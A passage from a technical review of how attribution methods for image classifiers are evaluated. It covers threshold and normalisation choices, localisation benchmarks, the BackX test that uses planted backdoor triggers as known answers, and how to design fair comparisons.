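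*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) includes the fixed-share rule in a similar test on 2,000 photos. Among the ten existing methods, Integrated Gradients had the lowest error with a fixed value (0.44), but SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM had lower errors than it did with a fixed share (0.49 against 0.51). The ten methods' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.55 with a fixed value but only from 0.49 to 0.52 with a fixed share, which fits that rule's tendency to narrow differences between methods.

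### Seven methods on 500 skin images

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) studied the fixed-value rule in more detail. It used a ResNet-18 that classifies photos of skin lesions as melanoma or not, and compared attribution maps with outlines of the lesions in 500 images. Four of the seven methods are versions of Integrated Gradients. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients scores over segments of the image and ranks whole segments.

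The table gives the mean IoU at three thresholds, with each method's rank in brackets. The last column gives the area under the curve of IoU against the threshold, which Aksoy proposes using instead of a single threshold.

| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | 0.184 (1) |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0.141 (2) |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | 0.117 (3) |
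| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | 0.115 (4) |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | 0.098 (5) |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | 0.097 (6) |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | 0.061 (7) |

The threshold changes the ranking. LIME rises from fourth place to first, and the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients drops from second to fourth. But LIME leads XRAI by only 0.008 at a threshold of 0.7, and Aksoy tested the differences between methods only on the area, so the swap between those two could be due to chance.

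LIME moves up the ranking because its IoU stays the same while the other methods' IoU falls. Aksoy attributes this to LIME's use of image segments, but XRAI also uses segments and loses almost half its IoU between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Segments with different coefficients should drop out at different thresholds. It is more likely that the LIME maps contained only the values 0 and 1 because a cut-off had been applied before the evaluation. If so, LIME's score depends on a threshold that the study did not vary. LIME also differed from the other methods in explaining probabilities rather than logits.

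The study's headline figure is a change of more than 235 percentage points from the choice of threshold, which Aksoy describes as a reversal of rankings. It comes from this formula:

relative difference = (area − IoU at the threshold) / IoU at the threshold

For plain Integrated Gradients, this is −32.9% at 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a spread of 235.6 points. The spread is large because the formula divides by an IoU of 0.020. It does not reflect a change of rank, since plain Integrated Gradients ranks last at every threshold. Its IoU fell by 0.07 between the two thresholds, while XRAI's fell by 0.13, yet XRAI's spread is only 58 points.

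Aksoy computes the area by integrating IoU over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, but doesn't divide by the width of that range, 0.9. A method with a constant IoU therefore gets an area 10% below that IoU. This accounts for all of LIME's reported 10% shortfall at every threshold, since 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.141. Dividing every area by 0.9 would give the average IoU and leave the ranking unchanged, but raise the headline spread from 236 to about 262 points.

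Lesion size also affected the ranking. Blur Integrated Gradients came second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.046 to 0.171. Part of any such rise is chance, because a random selection covering a share a of the image has an expected IoU of roughly

a·p / (a + p − a·p)

with an object that covers a share p. Aksoy's cut-offs for small and large lesions are about 7% and 14% of the image. A random fifth of the pixels would score about 0.05 at the first and 0.09 at the second. Grad-CAM's gain is much larger than that, so most of it probably reflects how poorly a coarse map fits a small lesion.

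### What the area still depends on

Averaging over thresholds removes the need to choose a single cut-off, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread between 0 and 1. In the ten-pixel example, the average IoU over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.51 for A and 0.68 for B, although A orders the pixels perfectly. Taking the square root of every score twice keeps the pixel order in both maps but raises the averages to 0.83 for A and 0.76 for B, so A now ranks above B.

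After min-max normalisation, one extreme pixel can lower the average, just as it lowers the IoU at a fixed threshold. This may partly explain why plain Integrated Gradients did so badly on the skin images. Clipping the maps at the 99th percentile and recomputing the areas would test this.

Average precision avoids the problem when the evaluator computes it separately for each image. The evaluator ranks the pixels from highest score to lowest, calculates at each object pixel the share of pixels up to and including it that belong to the object, and averages these shares. A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.95, regardless of how the scores are spaced.

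This advantage disappears if the evaluator pools the pixels of many images before computing the average. Suppose the object and background pixels score 0.9 and 0.5 in one image, and 0.4 and 0.1 in another. The object ranks above the background within each image, but in the pooled list the first image's background ranks above the second image's object. Dividing each map by its maximum corrects the pooled order, so the pooled score depends on normalisation even though it needs no threshold.

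### How a field's progress shrank

Researchers working on object localisation had run into these problems several years earlier. In weakly supervised localisation, they train a network with class labels only and then use its attribution map to draw a box around the object. They started with class activation mapping (CAM), a predecessor of Grad-CAM. Later methods still used CAM to draw their maps but changed the training so that the maps would cover more of the object. Between 2016 and 2019, reported accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of birds.

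Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, concluded that this progress was largely illusory. Earlier papers had used different thresholds and normalisations, and one had chosen its threshold by looking at a few pictures. The usual accuracy measure also required the network to classify the image correctly, so a better classifier could score higher without localising objects any better.

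Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods on three networks and three datasets. For each combination, they tried 30 random training configurations and kept the one that scored best on a small held-out set labelled with boxes or outlines. For the two datasets with box scores, they gave each method the map threshold that worked best on the test images, rather than choosing it on the held-out set. For the third, they used pooled average precision, which doesn't require choosing a threshold.

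Under these conditions, the best of the later methods beat CAM by 0.2 points on average (64.0 against 63.8). At a fixed threshold, a method that spreads its map over the whole object seems better than CAM, but it loses much of that advantage when CAM has a suitable threshold. Choe and colleagues also equalised the training budgets and the amount of data available for tuning, so the threshold was not the only cause.

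The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), uses a stricter box score and fully trained networks. It also repeats the comparison after dividing by the maximum instead of using min-max normalisation. The table shows each method's average difference from CAM, in points.

| Method | Min-max | Division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| SPG | −0.9 | −0.4 |
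| HaS | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| ACoL | −3.7 | −5.4 |

CutMix moves from just behind CAM to just ahead of it, although both scores are supposed to be independent of the threshold. Each score applies the same thresholds to many images, so it depends on how the maps' values compare across images after normalisation. The differences are small, so it is safest to treat the two methods as tied.

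The journal version also tests ordinary attribution methods on one of the datasets, after a wide blur. CAM had a pooled average precision of 60.5, Integrated Gradients 57.5, the plain gradient 54.8 and SmoothGrad 44.4. A fixed blob in the centre of every image scored 46.7, more than SmoothGrad.

Choosing the threshold on the test images gives every method its best possible score. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that this requires the true boxes, which nobody has in practice. They compared test-set thresholds with thresholds from a separate validation set. On the bird photos, ADL led HaS and ACoL with the test-set threshold, at 75.8% against 75.5% and 74.6%. With the validation threshold it fell behind both, at 72.7% against 74.7% and 73.5%. On ImageNet, the change lowered each method's score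 by less than one point.

Validation boxes generated with CLIP worked almost as well as human-drawn ones, but rougher boxes from an older algorithm reduced CAM's accuracy on birds from about 69% to 23%.

Box accuracy has a second threshold, the IoU at which a box counts as correct. Murtaza and colleagues report that on ImageNet, CAM located slightly more objects than HaS at the usual threshold of 0.5 (64.1% against 63.8%), while HaS had the higher average IoU (58.5% against 57.9%). HaS presumably drew somewhat better boxes on photos where both methods' boxes fell on the same side of 0.5.

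A method's lead is more convincing when it holds over the whole range of thresholds. In *Region-CAM* (2025), the new method locates objects better than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM at every map threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain its lead.

### The peak or the whole map

The Pointing Game needs no threshold because it uses only the highest-scoring pixel, ignoring the other 50,175 in a 224-by-224 image. A map can score a hit with nearly all its attribution on the background, and one stray pixel can turn an otherwise excellent map into a miss. Mass accuracy uses every pixel, so weak attribution spread over a large background lowers it.

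The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues applied both kinds of test to 1,000 ImageNet photos. It covered 13 methods and eight networks, although two of the methods work on only one network. The researchers always explained the predicted class and normalised every map the same way.

Their Pointing Game counts a hit when the peak lies inside a box around the object. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6. On a ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, which makes them hard to tell apart. They also measured mass accuracy against the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18. The table compares three methods.

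| Network | Grad-CAM, peak | VarGrad, peak | SmoothGrad, peak | Grad-CAM, mass | VarGrad, mass | SmoothGrad, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
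| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Grad-CAM on Swin-B falls from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. The two scores have different chance levels, so they are easier to compare when each is rescaled to make chance 0 and a perfect result 1. Grad-CAM then falls from 1.00 to 0.40, while VarGrad falls only from 0.29 to 0.26. Grad-CAM still leads on this network, but by much less.

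VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks in mass accuracy, and Nishankar and colleagues conclude from this that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the boxes. But VarGrad already tied or beat Grad-CAM on four networks in the Pointing Game. The count changes only because of MobileViT, where Grad-CAM's lead in the Pointing Game becomes a tie in mass accuracy. VarGrad's average across the networks does go from below Grad-CAM's in the Pointing Game (0.84 against 0.88) to above it in mass accuracy, but only slightly (0.50 against 0.49).

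The clearer reversal is between VarGrad and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad has the better peak score on six networks, but VarGrad has the better mass accuracy on five of those six and ties on the other. This could be because VarGrad is a variance, so its scores are in squared units, which tends to raise mass accuracy. The square root of a VarGrad map has its peak in the same place but would probably have a lower mass accuracy. Until someone scores that version, VarGrad's lead in mass accuracy is weak evidence that it locates objects better than SmoothGrad.

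The target also changed from a box to an outline, so it is hard to tell how much of Grad-CAM's fall comes from using the whole map. A map that filled the box evenly would always score a hit in the Pointing Game, but its mass accuracy would be only about 0.3. Running the Pointing Game against the outlines and measuring mass accuracy inside the boxes would separate the two effects. Coarse resolution also matters, because each Grad-CAM cell on Swin-B is 32 pixels wide and spills over the edge of the object.

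Grad-CAM performs badly on the two EfficientViT networks in both tests, and on EfficientViT-B2 its peak falls inside the box less often than a random point would. The Pointing Game's rankings of methods vary between networks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35.

The shared protocol makes these comparisons between networks cleaner, but the benchmark tests only one way of processing the maps. It takes absolute values, which matters most for occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients because the signs of their scores have a clear meaning. Nishankar and colleagues also did not measure mass accuracy for occlusion, LIME or RISE, so it is unknown whether LIME and occlusion, which have good peak scores, would also score well on it. RISE's mass accuracy would depend on min-max scaling, because RISE gives every pixel a positive score and the scaling subtracts the lowest score from all of them.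 Scoring the positive part of each map, its square root or a blurred copy would show which results depend on the protocol, and would require only the finished maps.

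## Testing the settings against a planted answer

To find out which setting is right, an evaluator needs a case where the answer is known. Yang and colleagues created such a case for images in BackX, a benchmark they published in 2024 and later revised. They hid a backdoor in an image classifier and used it to test both the attribution methods and the settings.

### How BackX works

A backdoor is a rule that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. They stamp a small pattern, the trigger, on some of the training images and relabel those images as a fixed target class t. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but predicts t whenever the trigger is present.

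The test uses a clean image x, a copy x̃ with the trigger added, and the set T of trigger pixels. The attribution method explains class t on x̃. The evaluator then replaces the k highest-scoring pixels in x̃ with the corresponding pixels from x, which gives a partly restored image x̂. If the method found the trigger, the model should no longer predict t on x̂.

BackX has three measures. The attack success rate is the share of N images, all from classes other than t, that the model still assigns to t:

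ASR = (1/N) Σ [prediction on x̂ = t]

The bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a lower rate after restoration is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger that the method found:

TR = |top k pixels ∩ T| / |T|

The fractional logit change shows how far the evidence for the target class fell, even when the prediction stayed the same. Taken relative to the logit before restoration, it is

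Δ = [z(t; x̃) − z(t; x̂)] / z(t; x̃)

Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3 square on a 32-by-32 image, and six of a method's top nine pixels lie inside it. Trigger recall is then 0.67, compared with about 0.01 for nine random pixels. If restoring the method's top nine pixels lowers the target logit from 12 to 3, the fractional change is 0.75.

The fractional change in the target logit can be misleading in comparisons between models. Adding 8 to every logit changes no prediction, but the target logit would then fall from 20 to 11, a fractional change of only 0.45. Dividing the drop by the full gap between the target logits of the triggered and clean images, z(t; x̃) − z(t; x), would avoid this.

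All three measures use only the order of the pixels. BackX can therefore test the treatment of sign, the output value and the baseline, but it provides no evidence about scaling or fixed thresholds.

The number of restored pixels, k, also affects recall, especially for coarse maps. On a 32-by-32 image, each cell of a 4-by-4 attribution grid covers 64 pixels. If the trigger lies inside the top cell and all the cell's pixels tie, restoring nine of them at random gives an expected recall of 0.14, while restoring all 64 gives a recall of 1. A method like Grad-CAM can score poorly or perfectly depending on k, so a curve over many values of k is more informative than one score.

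### Why plant a trigger

Yang and colleagues set out four criteria for a trustworthy benchmark. The model must stay the same during the evaluation, and the altered inputs should resemble its training data. The attributions should be verifiable, and the measure should respond to differences between them.

Deletion tests use images unlike those the model was trained on, and the remove-and-retrain test from Hooker and colleagues changes the model. BackX avoids both problems by replacing removed pixels with pixels from the clean image and leaving the model unchanged. The images at the start and end of the process also resemble the training data, which included both clean and triggered images.

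The images in between are less familiar to the model. A square with four of its nine pixels restored is an incomplete trigger, and the training data may not contain any incomplete triggers. Restoring these pixels changes the image much less than deleting half a photo does, but the model's response still depends on how it learned the trigger.

In this example, the trigger has four pixels, and the evaluator restores the two pixels that each method ranks highest. Method A picks trigger pixels 1 and 2, while method B picks trigger pixel 3 and a background pixel. The table shows whether the prediction recovers for three models that all respond perfectly to the complete trigger.

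| What the model needs in order to answer t | A (recall 0.50) | B (recall 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| All four trigger pixels | Recovers | Recovers |
| Any one of the four | Does not recover | Does not recover |
| Pixel 1 or pixel 2 | Recovers | Does not recover |

The attack success rate separates the methods only for the last model. Trigger recall favours A in every row, but it understates A's performance in the last one. A highlights every pixel that model uses, yet has a recall of only one half because the model doesn't use the other two trigger pixels. The trigger's location therefore doesn't fully show which pixels the model relies on.

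### Earlier backdoor tests

*What Do You See?* (2020) used triggers to evaluate attribution methods before BackX did, but it drew a box around the pixels that a method detected and computed the IoU with a box around the true trigger. One stray pixel can greatly lower that score. If a method finds all nine pixels of a trigger in one corner of a 32-by-32 image, plus one pixel in the opposite corner, the detected box covers the entire image and the IoU drops from 1 to 0.009, while trigger recall over the same ten pixels stays at 1.

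The earlier test also restored pixels from the clean image. Its recovering rate is the share of restored images that the model assigns to their true labels, which is stricter than checking that the model no longer predicts t. For example, if the model classifies a restored picture of a cat as a dog, the restoration counts as a success under the attack success rate but as a failure under the recovering rate. *What Do You See?* also measures how the restored image compares with the clean one, partly because a detected box that is too large or too small gives a low IoU even when it helps to remove the trigger.

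Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, criticised earlier backdoor tests for, among other things, failing to take absolute values. More fundamentally, they objected that a backdoored model often responds to patterns other than the planted trigger. If a different pattern in the same corner works equally well, the planted pixels are only one example of what the model learned, so they are an incomplete reference for judging attributions.

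Their solution is to change the training. At each step, an inner search looks for a trigger that differs from the planted one but still activates the backdoor strongly. The outer step then updates the model to weaken that trigger's effect while preserving the model's performance on clean and triggered images. This should bring the planted trigger closer to what the model uses, but it also makes the model even less like an ordinary one.

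The same problem applies to BackX when its models respond to alternative triggers. An evaluator can check for this by showing the model incomplete, shifted and recoloured triggers before scoring any attribution method. If half the square activates the backdoor as reliably as the whole, a method that highlights only that half, for a recall of 0.5, may be as good as one that highlights the whole square, for a recall of 1.

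### Absolute or original values

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs), and ImageNet. Each method is a gradient method, an integration method such as Integrated Gradients, or an activation method such as Grad-CAM.

Taking absolute values consistently helped the gradient methods, and a small example shows why it should. Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3 checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, and the model is linear, with a weight of +1 on each white pixel and −1 on each black one. Background pixels have small scores of both signs. The table gives the trigger recall for the top nine pixels.

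| Map | Original values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The black pixels support the target class by being dark, so their gradients are negative and a signed ranking puts them last. Taking absolute values moves them up the ranking. Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline multiplies each negative gradient by a negative difference from the baseline, so every trigger pixel has a positive score without taking absolute values. With a black baseline, that difference is zero, so the black pixels score exactly zero however the sign is handled.

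Taking absolute values can also worsen an integration method's ranking, because pixels of the original object may lower the target class's score. If one such pixel contributes −0.8 and each trigger pixel contributes +0.5, the signed ranking correctly puts the object pixel last, but the absolute ranking puts it first.

Yang and colleagues keep the original values for integration methods to preserve axioms such as completeness. This is reasonable when someone wants to read the map as a set of contributions, but it gives no reason to expect a better BackX score, because none of the three measures adds up attributions. Arras and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients had its best rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI with the maximum norm, which removes signs. Keeping the original values may therefore lower the scores of integration methods.

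For Grad-CAM without its ReLU, how the sign was treated made little difference. A trigger strong enough to override the rest of the image probably gives the cell containing it a large positive score, which ranks first either way.

### Logits, probabilities and contrasts

The choice of output value split the families differently, with activation methods doing better on probabilities and integration methods on logits.

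The result on integration methods may arise because backdoored models tend to be extremely confident. Suppose the gap between the target logit and the logit of the only competing class rises steadily from −20 to +20 between the baseline and the triggered image. The target probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99 while the gap goes from −4.6 to +4.6, which is 23% of the path. With 50 steps, only 11 or 12 determine nearly the entire map. If the gap goes from −100 to +100, only two or three steps do. The logit version uses every step about equally, so it should be less noisy. If this explanation is right, more steps would help the probability version and narrow the difference.

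High confidence can also cause a numerical fault. Once the gap exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. The usual way of computing the softmax gradient then gives the target logit a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, while the other logits keep their tiny weights. The resulting map shows how the trigger lowered the other logits but omits how it raised the target logit. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids this.

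For activation methods, the advantage of probabilities may come from softmax, which compares each class's logit with the others. Grad-CAM weights whole feature maps, and a feature that raises every logit gets a high weight under the logit but almost none under the probability. Using the probability therefore emphasizes the features that separate the target class from other classes, and the trigger should be prominent among them.

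Yang and colleagues also tested contrastive outputs. With a backdoor, the obvious class to contrast with the target is the one the model predicts for the clean image. The effect of this choice depends on how the evaluator handles the sign. For example, a trigger pixel might have a gradient of 2 on the target logit and 0 on the original class's logit, while an object pixel has gradients of 0 and 3.

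| Quantity ranked | Trigger pixel | Object pixel | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 2 | 0 | Trigger |
| Contrast, original values | 2 | −3 | Trigger |
| Contrast, absolute values | 2 | 3 | Object |

The poor result in the last row comes from combining a contrast with absolute values. An evaluator who tested sign on logits and then tested contrasts with absolute values would wrongly blame the contrast. The object pixel strongly supports the original class, so it is a correct part of the answer to "why the target class and not the original one?" BackX scores it as an error because only the trigger counts as correct. Such settings have to be tested in combination, and a poor score for a contrast with absolute values isn't evidence that the method explained the difference badly.

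### Better references, or a hint about the trigger

Recalibration changes the references of integration methods. *Recalibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, introduced the technique. It identifies valid points and integrates the gradients along a path that need not be straight, instead of using every point on the straight line from reference to input. It can reuse the references of existing methods and corrects their attributions without extra computation. It is partly meant to let people use the actual values of the attributions instead of the absolute ones, which fits the decision to score integration methods on original values.

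The checkerboard example shows that a poor reference can make trigger pixels disappear, so correcting references is reasonable. But a backdoor test can give some references high scores for the wrong reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the reference x′ is the clean image, this difference is zero everywhere outside the trigger. If we take absolute values, trigger recall is then perfect as long as the gradients inside the trigger aren't zero, even for a network with random weights.

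Some references are almost as revealing as the clean image, which nobody would use as the reference in a serious test. Heavily blurring the triggered image, for example, removes most of a nine-pixel square trigger but keeps the broad colours of everything else. The difference between the input and the blurred copy is largest at the trigger and at sharp edges, whatever the model has learned. A useful control is to multiply the same difference by random gradients and measure the recall. If recall is 0.6 with random gradients and 0.7 with the method, most of the method's score came from the reference.

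Recalibration itself involves choosing points along a path and does not need the clean image, so this objection doesn't show that its gains are spurious. The random-gradient control would show whether they are for each reference.

### Three datasets and two explanations

Yang and colleagues plausibly link some of the differences between datasets to the average brightness of the images and to the number of classes. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. A background pixel with a noisy gradient of 2 therefore scores 0.6 at a brightness of 0.3 and 1.2 at a brightness of 0.6. A white trigger pixel with a gradient of 1 scores 1, so it would rank above the background pixel in the dark image and below it in the bright one.

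The evidence for these links is thin, however. The table gives rounded figures for the standard versions of the datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Mean brightness (0 to 1) | Usual image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.47 | 32 × 32 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 0.32 | 15 to 250 pixels wide, usually resized |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.45 | Usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are almost equally bright, so the evidence for a link to brightness comes from comparing one dark dataset, GTSRB, with two brighter ones. GTSRB also differs from them because it contains only traffic signs, which have flat colours and sharp outlines and sit in the centre of the image. Any of these features could produce the same pattern.

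The number of classes at least takes three clearly different values, but three datasets are weak evidence of a trend. They can be ordered by the size of an effect in six ways, and in two of these the effect rises or falls steadily with the number of classes, so an unrelated effect would look like a trend one time in three.

There is also reason to doubt that the number of classes matters much in itself. Softmax weights the other classes by their probability, so if one of them has most of the probability not assigned to the target class, the contrast is almost the same with 10 classes as with 1,000. The number of classes should matter more when the target is contrasted with the unweighted average of all other classes.

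The two explanations are easy to test separately. One experiment would be to train models on ImageNet subsets of 10, 43 and 1,000 classes, with the same image size and trigger. Another would be to darken the CIFAR-10 images by a constant factor and retrain. If brightness is the cause, the CIFAR-10 results should move towards those for GTSRB.

### What the final ranking compares

Yang and colleagues use their findings to choose a setting for each family of methods, then rank the methods. They score the gradient methods on absolute values and the integration methods on original values, so a ranking across families compares methods under different settings.

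Suppose a gradient method has a trigger recall of 0.50 with original values and 0.70 with absolute values, and an integration method has 0.65 and 0.75. The integration method scores higher whenever both use the same rule. But if the gradient family uses absolute values and the integration family uses original values, the gradient method scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Rankings within a family are safer to rely on because all its methods use the same rule.

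The two rules also have different justifications. Absolute values are used for the gradient methods because they raised those methods' scores, while signs are kept for the integration methods on principle, regardless of the effect on their scores. An evaluator could defend either approach, but mixing them favors the gradient methods, because only their setting was chosen by score.

Choosing settings on the same benchmark used to rank the methods is a milder form of the per-method tuning in CLEVR-XAI, because one rule per family leaves less room to fit each method to the test. The risk that the rule suits this particular trigger is a bigger concern than luck. Signed gradients, for example, would look better with a white square than with a checkerboard. To check whether the choice carries over, one could choose the setting with one trigger and dataset, then rank the methods with a different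 trigger on another dataset.

### From triggers to ordinary objects

A setting that finds a nine-pixel trigger may do worse on an object that covers a third of the photo. A trigger is small and artificial and can decide the prediction on its own, whereas the evidence for a dog is usually spread over fur, ears and legs, and the model may need only some of it. The blur that helped Integrated Gradients on GridPG had a standard deviation of up to 64 pixels, which would spread a nine-pixel trigger across a large part of the image.

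Triggers are also unusual because each belongs to a single class. A pattern that raised every logit equally would not work as a backdoor, so BackX hardly tests the main weakness of logit maps, which is that they include evidence shared between classes. The good results for logits with integration methods are therefore weak evidence of how well logits explain a choice between a husky and a malamute.

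Two overlapping triggers would make a better test of this. An evaluator could train a model to predict class a from one pattern and class b from another, with half of each pattern's pixels shared. A map of z(a) − z(b) should highlight the pixels that distinguish the patterns, while a map of z(a) alone may also mark the shared half. The evaluator would still know the right answer, but the two classes would share some evidence, as ordinary classes do.

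The finding about gradients has the most support from other studies of any finding on settings. Dropping the sign also helped slightly in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues, and the maximum norm gave the plain gradient its best rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, where the targets are whole objects. The advice on logits and probabilities has no such support, and the numerical effects of extreme confidence may partly explain why it conflicts with the advice of Lerma and Lucas. An evaluator can reasonably take absolute values of gradients by default, but should compute attributions for both the logit and the probability on the model at hand.

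## Running a comparison that controls for these choices

A fair comparison depends mostly on decisions that the evaluator makes before seeing any scores. A sensible order is:

1. State the question that the explanation should answer.
2. Fix the target class and the output value from that question.
3. List the remaining choices.
4. Decide whether to fix each one, tune it or try several options.
5. Score the methods, together with baselines that ignore the model.
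6. Test whether the ranking holds across settings and images.
7. Report the settings and all the scores.

### From the question to a list of choices

Suppose the question is why a network classified a dog as a husky and not a malamute. The target class is "husky", and the output value is the husky logit minus the malamute logit. If a question doesn't determine the output value, that value is another open choice, along with others such as the layer, baseline, sign, pooling, normalisation, blur and thresholds.

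The list also needs to include the settings of the test itself, such as what replaces the deleted pixels in a deletion test. *Back to the Baseline* proves that in a linear model, replacing pixels with zero favours gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. This is because setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, whereas the effect of added noise depends only on the weight. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of replacement for its insertion and deletion scores.

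A test with stable rankings isn't necessarily a better test. *Back to the Baseline* found that insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 kinds of replacement, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data.

### Library defaults

Some choices have a right answer regardless of which method wins. For example, the evaluator should use enough random samples that adding more no longer changes the map. Library defaults are sometimes too low for this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the random starting weights within each dataset. They computed each map ten times and measured how far apart the results were.

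The defaults in Captum were 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, too few for many of the networks. A map counted as settled if the next step up in samples failed to halve the distance. On the news articles, LIME's maps counted as settled for one of 20 networks at 50 samples and for 19 at 100. KernelSHAP's counted as settled for none at 100 and for all 20 at 150. This standard was lenient, and KernelSHAP's average distance still fell from 1.71 at 150 samples to 0.95 at 300. Müller and colleagues conclude that evaluators should tune such numbers for each model. This tuning needs no ground truth, so it doesn't raise the problems that come with tuning for a high score.

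Default settings in scoring libraries can also cause problems. Nishankar and colleagues used Quantus, a library of tests for explanations, to compute faithfulness correlation. This metric compares the attribution of random sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are altered. They kept the default of 224 pixels per set but cut the number of sets per image from 100 to 20 to save time. Every average score was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not consistent across networks (p = 0.57).

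The set size may be part of the reason. 224 pixels make up 22% of a 32-by-32 image but only 0.4% of the 224-by-224 images in this benchmark, so altering them may barely affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the configuration they tested. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on models that read documents. They altered 20%, 40% and 60% of the features and got very similar rankings at all three levels.

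The name of a method doesn't specify its implementation either. Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's average instability under small input changes on ViT-B/16 as 1.94 in their main experiment, but 0.27 when they reran it on 100 images with their own code. They attribute the difference to the code and the choice of layer.

### Three designs

The simplest design applies the same setting to every method. It measures how the methods compare for someone who uses exactly that setting. It requires only one map per method and image, but it favours the methods that suit that setting.

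*DocXEval* compares 13 methods on four models and eight datasets of documents such as forms and receipts. Saifullah and colleagues add up every method's scores over the same words and image patches, so that coarse methods gain no advantage from their resolution. But their deletion tests remove those same words and patches, and fill the gaps with the same neutral values that the attribution methods use. Occlusion works in nearly the same way as these tests, and it ranked as the most faithful method overall. It may deserve that rank, but a test with different replacement values would be better evidence.

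The way they chose the neutral values is worth copying. They removed random words and patches, tried several replacement values, and kept those that reduced the model's performance least, since a larger drop is more likely to reflect unfamiliar input. This choice doesn't depend on how the attribution methods score, so nobody can use it to favour one method.

A second design chooses the best setting for each method on held-out data and reports scores on other data. It measures what each method can achieve when a user has suitable examples to tune on. Scoring on separate data keeps lucky settings from inflating the scores. Choosing thresholds on a validation set changed the order of localisation methods on bird photos. The design still favours methods with many settings to try, as the tuning in CLEVR-XAI did. Giving each method the same number of trials reduces this advantage. The design requires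 a full search on the tuning data, and for overlap tests somebody also has to outline the objects in that data.

The third design scores every method under every reasonable combination of settings. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis, a term Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016 for analysing all the datasets that reasonable processing choices can produce. It measures how much a conclusion depends on the settings. Which methods it favours depends on how the scores are summarised, since a worst-case score favours methods whose scores vary little, while an average favours methods that suit the options appearing most often in the grid.

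Testing every combination of these choices often takes less computation than the number of combinations suggests. Three output values, three treatments of sign, four blurs and three thresholds make 108 settings, but only a change of output value requires new maps. With occlusion and LIME, even those maps need no further runs of the model, because each run gives all the logits, from which every output value can be computed. Saifullah and colleagues use the same method to explain many predictions at once. It can save a lot of time with occlusion, which took 11 seconds per explanation in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. At that rate, 1,000 images would take about three hours. Deletion tests need more computation, because every new pixel order requires more runs of the model.

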